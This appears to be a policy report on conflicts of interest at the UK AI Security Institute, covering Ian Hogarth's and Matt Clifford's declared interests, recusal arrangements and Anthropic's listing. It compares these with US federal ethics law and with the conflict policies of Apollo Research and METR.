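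Either way, it is unclear which restrictions now apply to him. If his appointment lapsed and a new one began, someone needed to renew the 2023 agreement on his investments and his work at Plural, and after July 2026 someone at the Cabinet Office needed to take responsibility for it. The government has not confirmed that either happened.

His interests may also have changed since February 2025, when he was a director of six companies, including Oriole Networks, which develops optical connections for AI data centres, and Proxima Fusion, a German fusion energy company. As a partner in an active venture capital firm, he could easily have joined or left several boards in the next 21 months.

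### How the type of appointment decides what the public sees

DSIT kept registers only for board and committee members and direct ministerial appointees, so other civil servants had no entry, however important their jobs. The table compares the institute's leaders with Suzanne Ashman, the civil servant who runs the government's Sovereign AI fund.

| Person and post | Relevant interest on the public record | Type of appointment | Published declaration |
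|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, chair until 9 December 2025 | Investments in AI companies; partner at Plural | Direct ministerial | Register, last updated in February 2025 |
| Hogarth, named as chair in November 2026 | No update since February 2025 | Not published | No newer register found |
| Leung, prime minister's adviser, 2025 to 2026 | Former job at OpenAI | Not published | None found |
| Leung, vice-chair since autumn 2026 | Former job at OpenAI; Hoover fellowship | Not published | None found |
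| De Zoete, director since August 2026 | Investor in over a hundred start-ups | Almost certainly civil service | None found |
| Ashman, head of the Sovereign AI fund | Former partner in venture capital firms | Civil service | Short statement that names no holdings |

The desk note lists three reasons for ministers to make a direct appointment: to get specialist advice, to have someone champion an issue or represent the government in public, and to have someone carry out a task, such as a review, independently of a department. Managing a large staff of researchers fits none of these very well, so the person who does it is usually a civil servant. The government therefore publishes less about the director than about the part-time chair.

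One reason to treat ministers' appointees differently is that a minister can choose them without an open competition, and publicity makes it harder to reward a friend. Civil servants normally compete for their posts, but the best candidate in a fair competition would still have a conflict of interest if they owned shares in a company the institute tests.

Departments already publish useful entries without exposing someone's whole finances. DSIT's *Lord Willetts' declared outside interests* (2025) names companies in which Willetts, who chairs the UK Space Agency's board, has an interest, including one he owns outright. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT, 2026) publishes its board members' relevant interests and explains that they may have others that it knows about and considers irrelevant. A similar entry for de Zoete could list his AI and security investments and leave out the rest.

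### Suzanne Ashman's declaration

Ashman spent a decade as an investor and was a general partner at the venture capital firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). She joined that government unit in May 2026 and took charge of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies. She could face a conflict of interest if a company she backed at her old firms asked the fund for money.

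That month, an MP asked how DSIT would handle conflicts arising from Ashman's venture capital career and her "personal connections". Narayan replied that Ashman was recused from decisions that might affect her personal or financial interests, and that DSIT's permanent secretary had agreed the mitigations after detailed discussion (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026).

The declaration on Sovereign AI's website, dated August 2026, adds very little to the minister's answer in May. It contains almost the same two sentences, after a longer passage on her recruitment, which involved five stages and more than 60 candidates. It does not name any company from which she is recused or address the personal connections that the MP had asked about. It also does not state whether she still has investments through LocalGlobe or Latitude, which is a significant omission because partners in venture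 capital firms often keep a right to a share of the profits for years after they leave.

Even so, the document is a useful precedent. It shows that a department can publicly identify a civil servant who has conflicts, name the main mitigation and record who approved it, all on one short page. The institute could publish a similar page about its director within a week. Ashman's case does not show whether a department would also name a civil servant's investments, which is a harder question.

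Ashman's statement would also be less reassuring if the institute copied it word for word. An investment fund decides on one company at a time, so a recused person can leave the room while the others decide. Ashman chairs the committee that makes these decisions, but it reports monthly to the board of the government company through which the fund invests, and someone there could notice if she took part when she should not have. The institute's director, by contrast, can affect every developer with one decision about what to test, so a declaration from him would need to list the companies and the kinds of decision he avoids.

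The break-up of DSIT also affected Ashman. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that responsibility for the fund is now split between the Cabinet Office and the new business department. Her declaration does not make clear which permanent secretary now checks that she keeps to the agreement.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which weakened the most common practical objection to forced sales, that shares in a private company are hard to price and sell. The company had sold the shares to investors at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that they had fallen to $88.30 by the next day's close.

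OpenAI remains private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December the likely date was the first half of 2027.

A manager can now look up what an Anthropic holding is worth. A holding of 10,000 shares was worth $1,115,000 at the opening price and $883,000 at the end of the next day. That is a large drop, but the price is public, and nobody has to negotiate a valuation with the company. The value of an OpenAI stake is still open to dispute. In September the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested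 than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A recruit who declared OpenAI units that autumn could have used either valuation, and might not have found a buyer at either.

However, Anthropic's former employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Current and former staff could sell up to 10% of their combined locked-up holdings from the first day of trading, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. By then, on MarketWatch's figures, the lock-up will have released roughly a tenth of the shares (about 1.6 billion of some 15.5 billion). Another 1.7 billion follow after the company's annual results, and the rest in stages over the next year. A former Anthropic employee at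 the institute may therefore have to keep part of her stake until late 2027.

But she now has a timetable for selling, unlike a former employee waiting for a tender offer. Her manager could require her to sell each batch when the lock-up releases it and to stay away from Anthropic's models until she has sold the last batch. She would be selling to strangers at the market price, so she would not need a rule like the one that fixed Hogarth's sales at June 2023 prices, and nobody would have to wonder whether she had done a friend a favour. She would miss any later rise in the share price, but she could invest the money elsewhere. She might gain by selling early, since MarketWatch's columnist, the fund manager Michael Kramer, expects the price to drift down if holders sell as the lock-up releases more shares.

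The case for requiring testers to sell listed shares is therefore much stronger than it was in 2023. The same rule would be unfair to a former OpenAI employee who has no way to sell. The institute could ask her to promise in writing to sell as soon as she can, and recuse her until then. This would treat the two recruits differently, but only because one of them can already sell.

Listing also creates new problems. A tester who learns of a serious flaw in Anthropic's next model before the public does could now commit insider dealing if she sells her shares. The institute might want her to sell just when the law forbids it. She can largely avoid this by giving a broker fixed instructions, with dates and amounts, before she sees any results.

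Staff who have never worked for a developer can also now buy Anthropic shares through any broker that deals in American shares. Declarations on joining will not cover these purchases. A ban on buying shares in developers, with an exception for pensions and broad funds, would cover them and burden staff very little.

Alphabet shares also need closer scrutiny than before. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15%. A former Google DeepMind researcher who has kept her Alphabet shares therefore has an indirect stake in Anthropic. The stake is small relative to Alphabet's whole business, but moving her from testing Google's models to testing Anthropic's would not entirely remove her conflict.

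## Matt Clifford: from the institute's advisory board to Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped set up the institute and served on its advisory board, became an executive at Anthropic in September 2026. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm that backs people starting technology companies. He represented Rishi Sunak at the 2023 AI safety summit, wrote the government's action plan for AI under Keir Starmer, and then advised Starmer on AI opportunities, unpaid, for six months. Throughout this time he also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. He had been its chair since July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

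### His time on the advisory board

DSIT dated Clifford's membership of the advisory board from 3 November 2023, the day after his summit post ended. But by 8 September he was already vice-chair of the expert advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, as the institute was then called, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023). DSIT probably began counting when the taskforce became the institute.

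The date he left the board is harder to establish. DSIT described the role as "ongoing" in February 2025. That June he announced that he would leave his post as the Prime Minister's AI adviser for family reasons, and Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* still placed him on the institute's board. UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor* (2025) reported that he would keep his posts at ARIA and Entrepreneur First and did not mention the institute. ARIA's updated register listed the institute role in January 2026, but also listed the adviser post, which he had left five months earlier, so the entry was probably out of date.

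No end date for Clifford's role on the advisory board appears to be public. DSIT once called him vice-chair of the institute, a title that the Cabinet Office gave to Jade Leung in September 2026. If it was the same post, he had left by then. The date matters because he told officials about the Anthropic job in July 2026, and if he was still on the board then, his conflict would have been much more direct than one at ARIA. Neither ministers nor MPs raised this possibility in their published letters, which is some evidence that he had already left.

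### The information request of 2024

DSIT published nothing about Clifford's interests during his first 11 months on the board. On 12 September 2024 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to request copies of his declarations, including the one for his institute role. The request also covered Saul Klein, who, like Clifford, owned shares in the AI company Faculty and held a government post.

DSIT replied on 10 October and published Clifford's declaration the same day, so the request probably prompted the publication. DSIT technically refused to send a copy because the declaration was now online, and said it had published it in recognition of "the wider public interest". The member of the public who made the request had waited four weeks for something close to what the Lords committee had spent a year seeking for Hogarth.

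DSIT withheld the value of Clifford's shareholdings as personal data. It released a partly redacted copy of his appointment letter for the action plan. It could not say how many potential conflicts it had identified for that role because it had not kept a total. A total alone would have meant little, since one large stake can matter more than ten small ones. The department instead pointed to the letter's mitigations, which it called "comprehensive and robust".

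None of the direct holdings Clifford declared was in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He also declared that a family member worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, and had been on secondment to DSIT.

### Freezing investments instead of selling them

The conditions DSIT later published were for Clifford's job as the prime minister's adviser, which began in January 2025. DSIT published no separate conditions for his institute role, and wrote in the adviser's terms that it did not expect the two posts to conflict. The published conditions therefore do not show what he had to do during his first 14 months on the institute's board.

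As adviser, Clifford could keep nearly all his AI investments, but he could not make new ones or change the size of his existing holdings without the permanent secretary's written consent. He had to stay out of decisions to buy or sell AI investments and out of public procurement decisions, apparently even those in which he had no stake. His passive fund holdings were restricted in the same way as his shares.

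A freeze prevents an official from buying shares before good news or selling them before bad news, but he can still profit when a policy he recommended raises the value of shares he already owns. In an invented example, an adviser owns £50,000 of shares in a data-centre software company. He recommends that the state support data centres, and a year later the shares are worth £200,000. Under a freeze, he can keep the shares and sell them after he leaves, gaining £150,000. Under an agreement like Hogarth's, he would have had to sell them for £50,000 and would gain nothing.

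If Clifford got permission to sell shares during his appointment, DSIT's permanent secretary could decide whether he kept any rise in their value since the day before he started. But the published conditions did not limit gains on shares he held until he left.

There were practical reasons to treat the two men differently. Hogarth had owned part of a developer whose models his staff would test, and selling that stake removed a specific conflict. Clifford had stakes in dozens of small private companies, and selling them could have taken longer than his one-year appointment. Most of these companies had little to do with any single decision, but his job was to promote AI across the whole economy, so many of them stood to gain a little from its success.

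Another condition required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Read strictly, this would have kept him out of much of his job, because policies that help AI companies in general also help their investors. DSIT must have meant something narrower, perhaps only decisions that affected one of his companies in particular, but it did not define the limit.

Entrepreneur First needed its own rules because it kept investing while Clifford, its co-founder, advised the prime minister. Clifford was recused from its investment decisions, and the firm had to avoid investing in any AI company he had advised or coached since his appointment. Without that rule, he could have used his knowledge of government plans to guide a start-up while his colleagues bought shares in it. The permanent secretary could lift these restrictions after confirming that Clifford had no commercially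 valuable confidential information about the relevant part of the industry. The terms did not require him to give up his share of any profit the firm made.

Faculty was the only company whose shares Clifford had to sell. The agreement required him to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them, and if he had not done so within six months, he and DSIT would have to discuss what to do next. DSIT recorded the sale as complete on 24 February 2025, six weeks after his appointment. It did not explain why it singled out Faculty, or why he had to sell the shares for the adviser's job after being allowed to hold them for more than a year on the institute's advisory board. The most likely reason is the wider scope of the new job.

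### The role at Hakluyt Capital

Clifford's published declaration omitted his role at Hakluyt Capital. In January 2025 Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that in June 2024 he had joined the advisory board of the £40 million fund, which invested in AI companies. He began work on the government's AI action plan the following month. Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, had set up the fund and reportedly kept an interest in it.

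When the newsletter asked why the register left out this role, DSIT replied that Clifford had already left the fund. But Hakluyt Capital's website still listed him, and the fund then said he had stepped down that same week, as the newsletter was starting to ask questions. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no advisory board meetings and given no advice on any AI company.

Democracy for Sale understood that Clifford had told DSIT about both Hakluyt Capital and his interests through Entrepreneur First, and that DSIT had left them out of the register. The article's headline nevertheless suggests that he hid the role. DSIT said only that he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and did not explain the omission.

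The missing interests included a stake of about 12% in Accurx, which Entrepreneur First held for Clifford and other investors. Accurx had earned at least £27 million in four years by selling messaging and booking software to the National Health Service. Clifford said he had never worked on health policy that affected the company. DSIT apparently regarded Entrepreneur First's investments as commercially sensitive, the same reason it had given for keeping Hogarth's signed statement private.

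Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the decision not to publish all of Clifford's interests a "failure of government". His criticism is fair on the Hakluyt role, because an unpaid advisory board seat does not seem commercially sensitive, particularly when the fund had listed it on its own website. In *Matt Clifford*, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament on 21 January that Clifford's interests and mitigations were on the government's website, but did not mention that some were missing. DSIT updated the register in February but still entered "None declared" under previous outside roles, although Clifford had left Hakluyt Capital a month earlier.

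A published register can therefore mislead readers more than no register would, if they assume it is complete. DSIT had not yet published Clifford's entry when he was writing the action plan. Anyone who checked it after October would have found a long list of companies and no sign that the department had left anything out.

### Anthropic and the chairmanship of ARIA

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. He wanted to remain ARIA's part-time chair while working full-time as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. The job covers the company's dealings with governments outside North America, including Britain's. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he would join a 70-person policy and global affairs team.

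After the break-up of DSIT, ARIA had come under the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The department's officials concluded that mitigations could deal with the conflict. In August the interim permanent secretary agreed that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, with safeguards to stop the company from benefiting from what he learned at ARIA. The department did not publish these steps at the time. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later described them in a letter to MPs.

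Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a statement in which the company argued that ARIA's staff, not its chair, decided what to buy and which projects to fund. This is a reasonable defence of day-to-day spending, but ARIA was also one of Anthropic's customers. It had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to a report by the news site Sifted, summarised in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford had no part in those commercial discussions and could not see them.

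Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information.

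Two days later Clifford decided to leave ARIA, and he announced the decision on 7 September. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) quotes his post, in which he said that he did not want his new job to become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts can be true, since he could have seen that his position was untenable without anyone telling him so.

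The same day, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the business secretary to publish the assessments and the advice behind them. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies. He requested a reply by 11 September, but none appears to be public.

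McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, on stricter terms than those of August:

- He had to stay out of discussions and decisions about the wider AI sector that could give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He could not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage.
- ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic during the period, and he would see no papers about possible ones.
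- He could not use the chairmanship to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might clash with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.

ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using these mitigations, which is a stronger check than any the government has published for the institute. The government promised regular reviews of Hogarth's interests but never said that anyone was recording when he stepped aside. A fortnightly report creates such a record while people still remember the meetings.

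McDonald did not mention ARIA's existing licence with Anthropic, so it is unclear what would have happened if the licence had come up for renewal. He also did not mention shares. Executives at developers normally receive equity, though no public record shows whether Clifford did. ARIA's register would not have shown this, because ARIA collects details of its board members' personal shareholdings but doesn't publish them. DSIT had published the names of Clifford's companies under the same code of conduct that McDonald's officials used to assess Clifford's position at ARIA.

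### When recusal is not enough

Onwurah also asked whether any conflict would be "too significant to be managed through recusal" and would require a change of role. McDonald did not answer directly, but said that he was confident in the new terms and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. Clifford's departure does not settle the question either, because the department had decided that he could stay before he changed his mind.

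The civil service guidance lists ending a role among the ways to remove an actual conflict, but it sets no threshold for when someone should do so. One way to set it is to ask how much of the job a person can still do after stepping aside from everything the conflict affects. In an invented example, ARIA's board makes 40 decisions a year, six of which could benefit Anthropic. A recused chair can still take part in the other 34, or 85%. If the institute's advisory board also makes 40 decisions, and 34 concern the testing of leading models, an Anthropic executive could take part in only six.

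Access to confidential information is a separate problem. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group called The New Contract, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, has such information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, one of them for a reported $400 million. Suppose ARIA's board hears in May that a company it funds will run out of money by autumn. Nobody connects this with Anthropic, so Clifford stays for the discussion. In July Anthropic considers buying the company, and Clifford, one of its executives, already knows that the owners may have to accept a low price.

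Recusal cannot solve this, because nobody could have known in May that there was anything to recuse him from. A promise of confidentiality would forbid him to pass on the information, but he might find it hard to ignore what he knew if a colleague asked whether the price seemed high. The risk is greater with a current employee than with a former one, because a current employee has a duty to help the company.

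The dispute was about ARIA, so it does not show how recusal has worked at the institute. It also does not show that recusal failed at ARIA. The Next Web noted that nobody had alleged any impropriety by Clifford. The arrangement collapsed four days after MPs learned of it because they did not find it credible.

But the case shows how a government department recently applied the code that DSIT had also used for the institute's chair and for Clifford. Officials had a month to consider whether a full-time executive of a developer could chair a public body that bought from that developer, and they decided that recusal was enough. The same reasoning would have had a much worse result for the institute's advisory board, because almost everything the institute does affects Anthropic or its competitors. The sensible limit for the institute is that nobody currently employed by a developer, including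 secondees, should help to choose its tests or judge their results. For a former employee who has sold her shares, a period of recusal from her old company's models may be enough.

### From government to the developers

Clifford's new job could bring him into contact with the institute again, this time on Anthropic's behalf. On 9 September, a week after his appointment became public, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. Nothing links Clifford to that decision, and the White House's request to both Anthropic and OpenAI is enough to explain it. But negotiating access for foreign governments is a natural part of his job. After at least 15 months on the advisory board, he knows how the institute's leaders think and perhaps what they would settle for.

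The terms of his adviser post offered little protection against this, because they covered confidentiality and his later investments but not later jobs. The Business Appointment Rules would still have applied to a senior civil servant who took the Anthropic job 13 months after leaving, but they do not list direct ministerial appointees such as Clifford.

Other people who moved from Downing Street to Anthropic had to go through a public process. ACOBA, the committee that then vetted such moves, published its advice on Rishi Sunak, who had created the institute as prime minister and became a paid senior adviser to the company (ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025)). It also published advice on his former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, who joined Anthropic's external affairs team. ACOBA's *Advice letter Liam Booth-Smith External Affairs Anthropic PBC* records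 the Cabinet Office's view that he had no particularly sensitive information that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage, partly because DSIT had been in charge of AI policy. ACOBA still saw risks in his contacts and in the unknown nature of his work for the company.

The same reasoning would lead to stricter conditions for an institute tester who left for a developer. She might know which attacks had worked on a rival's unreleased model, which is far more useful to a developer than general knowledge of government. A department that followed this reasoning would at least keep her away from work on the safeguards she had tested, and might make her wait until the rival's model was out of date. But such conditions would normally stay confidential, and the government does not publish a list of the developers that former institute staff have joined. The rival might never find out what conditions,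 if any, she had left under.

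## How other organisations that test AI models handle the same conflicts

The closest counterpart to the AI Security Institute is a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

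The centre recruits from the same few companies as the institute and also depends on their goodwill. But its staff can go to prison for working on a matter in which they have a financial interest, while British civil servants face no directly equivalent offence.

### The federal conflict of interest law

Under section 208 of Title 18 of the United States Code, officials commit an offence if they take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that they know affects their finances. Giving advice, making a recommendation and investigating all count as taking part, so running a safety test probably would too. The law treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners as the official's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the official acted wilfully.

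The hypothetical researcher with £600,000 in her old company could test its next model in Britain if her line manager allowed it. At the American centre, she would risk prosecution by doing so, even with her manager's informal approval.

The offence applies only if the matter concerns specific companies or an identifiable group of them, and its effect on the official's finances is "direct and predictable". A test of one company's model easily meets the first condition. A testing standard for the handful of leading developers probably meets it too, so the law could stop a shareholder from setting the threshold for an alarming result, which recusal from one company's tests would not do. It is less clear that a test meets the second condition, because the centre can't block a release and a defence lawyer could call the test's effect on the share price speculative. No court appears to have decided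 the point for AI testing, and a cautious ethics official would tell the researcher not to take part.

Section 208 also treats a company's financial interests as an official's own once the official starts negotiating for a job there. An American tester who was discussing a job at a developer would therefore have to stop testing that developer's models at once. The departing officials whose conditions DSIT published only had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve their new employer.

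### Exemptions, waivers and tax relief

The government exempts small holdings. An official who owns up to $15,000 of a company's publicly traded shares, counting those of a spouse and minor children, may normally work on a matter to which the company is a party. For broader matters, such as a standard for a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them together. Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their value.

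These limits do not cover shares in a private company, so even a $500 stake in OpenAI could disqualify a tester. They began to cover Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026. At the closing price on the second day of trading, $88.30, an official could own up to 169 Anthropic shares and still test its models. Very few former staff who had earned a full grant would hold few enough shares to benefit.

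An agency can also waive the law for an individual official once the official has fully disclosed the interest and the agency has concluded in writing that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect their work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, received waivers in 2025 and kept some of his technology investments. Waivers can therefore make the law much less strict in practice than its penalties suggest, though anyone can request a copy and read the agency's reasons. The British government has published nothing as detailed about why it let Matt Clifford keep most of his AI shares.

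An official who has to sell shares can apply for a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics, which supervises these rules. Suppose a recruit sells shares for $600,000 that cost her $100,000. At 20%, she would owe $100,000 in tax on the gain. If she obtains the certificate before selling and puts the money into Treasury bonds or a diversified fund within 60 days, she can postpone that tax until she sells the new investment. Part-time advisers classed as "special government employees" cannot use this relief. DSIT's published terms for Ian Hogarth and Clifford include nothing similar, although DSIT required both men to sell shares.

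The certificate does not compensate sellers if the share price later rises, and it does not help owners of private shares who have no buyer. Until they can sell, they have to stay out of work that affects those shares.

### Past employers and public disclosure

Federal ethics regulations restrict even recruits who have sold all their shares. For one year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters to which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can make an exception when it needs the person badly enough. The period rises to two years if the employer made the recruit an unusual payment of more than $10,000 because of the move to government. This might apply if a developer let someone keep unvested equity when they left for government. Breaching these regulations can lead to disciplinary action but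 is not in itself a crime.

A one-year bar is a modest safeguard, but it is more than the British institute has published for its own recruits.

Senior American officials also file financial reports that the public can obtain. They name their investments and give a value range for each. More junior staff whose work could involve conflicts file confidential reports. If the American system applied to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, he would probably have to list any of his hundred-odd start-ups that he still owned. Outsiders would learn as little about ordinary testers from the confidential reports as they do from the British declarations.

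Some agencies go further and restrict share ownership. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, bars many of its staff from holding shares in the drug companies it regulates. No similar ban appears to cover the AI testing centre.

### Former developer staff at the American centre

The U.S. Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the centre's head of AI safety in 2024. When he took the job, he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Public records do not appear to show whether he had kept any OpenAI equity or which tests, if any, he stayed out of. Jacob Hilton has said that several posts like this required people to give up their equity, which fits American law better than any published British rule.

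In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. Within days, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he used to work for Anthropic.

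Burns's removal should not be treated as strict enforcement of the conflict rules, since he could have sold any equity he had and handed work on Anthropic's models to a deputy for a year. The administration was also on bad terms with the company. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, may have contributed to the bad relations. The Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If they are right, the White House used Burns's past job to judge his political loyalty.

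Fall resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has run the centre since then, alongside his main job. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Testers who own no shares in a developer could still face that kind of pressure, and section 208 would not protect them from it.

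The law's gaps also affect more senior officials. The campaign group Public Citizen reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, finished selling his stake in the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald four months late. He sold it to trusts for his four adult children, two of whom run the firm. Section 208 covers the interests of an official's minor children but not those of adult children. Lutnick has promoted the construction of AI data centres while in office.

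### Apollo Research

Private evaluators have no criminal law of this kind to enforce, so they write their own rules. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests models for deception and related behaviour, often on contract for the developers. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published that November, it set out four rules:

- It takes no work for which the payment depends on the result.
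- It accepts no separate grants or investments from companies that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in a company from the evaluation of that company.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The third rule is clearer than anything the British institute has published for its researchers. It applies without a manager first having to decide whether the interest matters. But Apollo did not publish a minimum value, or explain whether a shareholder may help to design a test that a colleague then runs. The recusal also covers only "that specific evaluation", so someone with OpenAI units could apparently still evaluate Anthropic.

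Apollo asks developers to pay a market price for its work, which creates a conflict of interest for the organisation itself. It bans pay that depends on results, but a harsh report could still lose it future work. If a developer paid £200,000 for each of three evaluations a year, a harsh report on the first could cost Apollo the other £400,000. Accountants have a similar problem with the companies they audit. The British institute avoids this problem because taxpayers fund its tests, though it too could lose access to models.

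### METR and Beth Barnes's OpenAI equity

METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. This rule used to be less strict. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from such employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The UK AI Safety Institute is one of METR's funders and partners.

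In the public summary of its conflict of interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose in its assessments of companies any that remain. Readers of an assessment can then see if an assessor has a stake in the developer, without having to find a register or make an information request.

But readers have to trust METR to recognise the conflict. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains no conflict of interest statement. There may have been nothing to disclose, but a line confirming this would have been useful. The review does say that Anthropic had the right to check the text for confidential material before publication, and that it requested no changes. An earlier draft listed 23 problems with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic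 had fixed some of the others. A suspicious reader might think METR had softened its criticism, so it helps that METR gave both sets of figures.

METR was similarly frank in its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may have been reasonable, but they show that an evaluator with no shares in the companies and no fees from them can still have reasons to be tactful.

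METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. In a 2024 comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the previous year to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She said she would have sold sooner, but she could sell only intermittently, and OpenAI had refused to let her donate the equity, put it in a charitable fund or give it to another employee. She had therefore made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to give away 80% of whatever she eventually received.

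The pledge reduced her financial interest but did not remove it. If her units had been worth $1 million, she would have kept $200,000, and she might also have cared how much the charities got. She may still have owned the equity when her team tested OpenAI's GPT-4, before its release in March 2023. Her account is good evidence that people can want to sell but be unable to. If a government ordered recruits to sell before their first day, some could not comply because their old employer would not allow it.

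### The rules side by side

The table compares each organisation's published position. The British column covers the researchers and leaves out Hogarth, because his terms as chair were stricter and more public.

| | UK institute's researchers | US testing centre | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | Yes, on joining and when interests change | Yes, on official forms for senior staff and others in sensitive jobs | Implied by its recusal rule | Not in its policy summary |
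| Ban on equity in developers | No general ban published | No general ban, but the law may force a choice between selling and stepping aside | None published | Not in its policy summary |
| Recusal | Managers probably decide case by case | Required by criminal law, apart from exemptions and waivers | Required for the company concerned | Reduces conflicts "where possible" |
| Cooling-off after a developer job | None published | Normally one year for matters involving the old employer | None published | Not in its policy summary |
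| Publication | Nothing about individual researchers | Senior officials' reports and waivers on request | No commitment to publish | Remaining conflicts disclosed in company assessments |
| Penalty for breach | Disciplinary action | Up to five years in prison for wilful breaches of section 208 | None published | Not in its policy summary |

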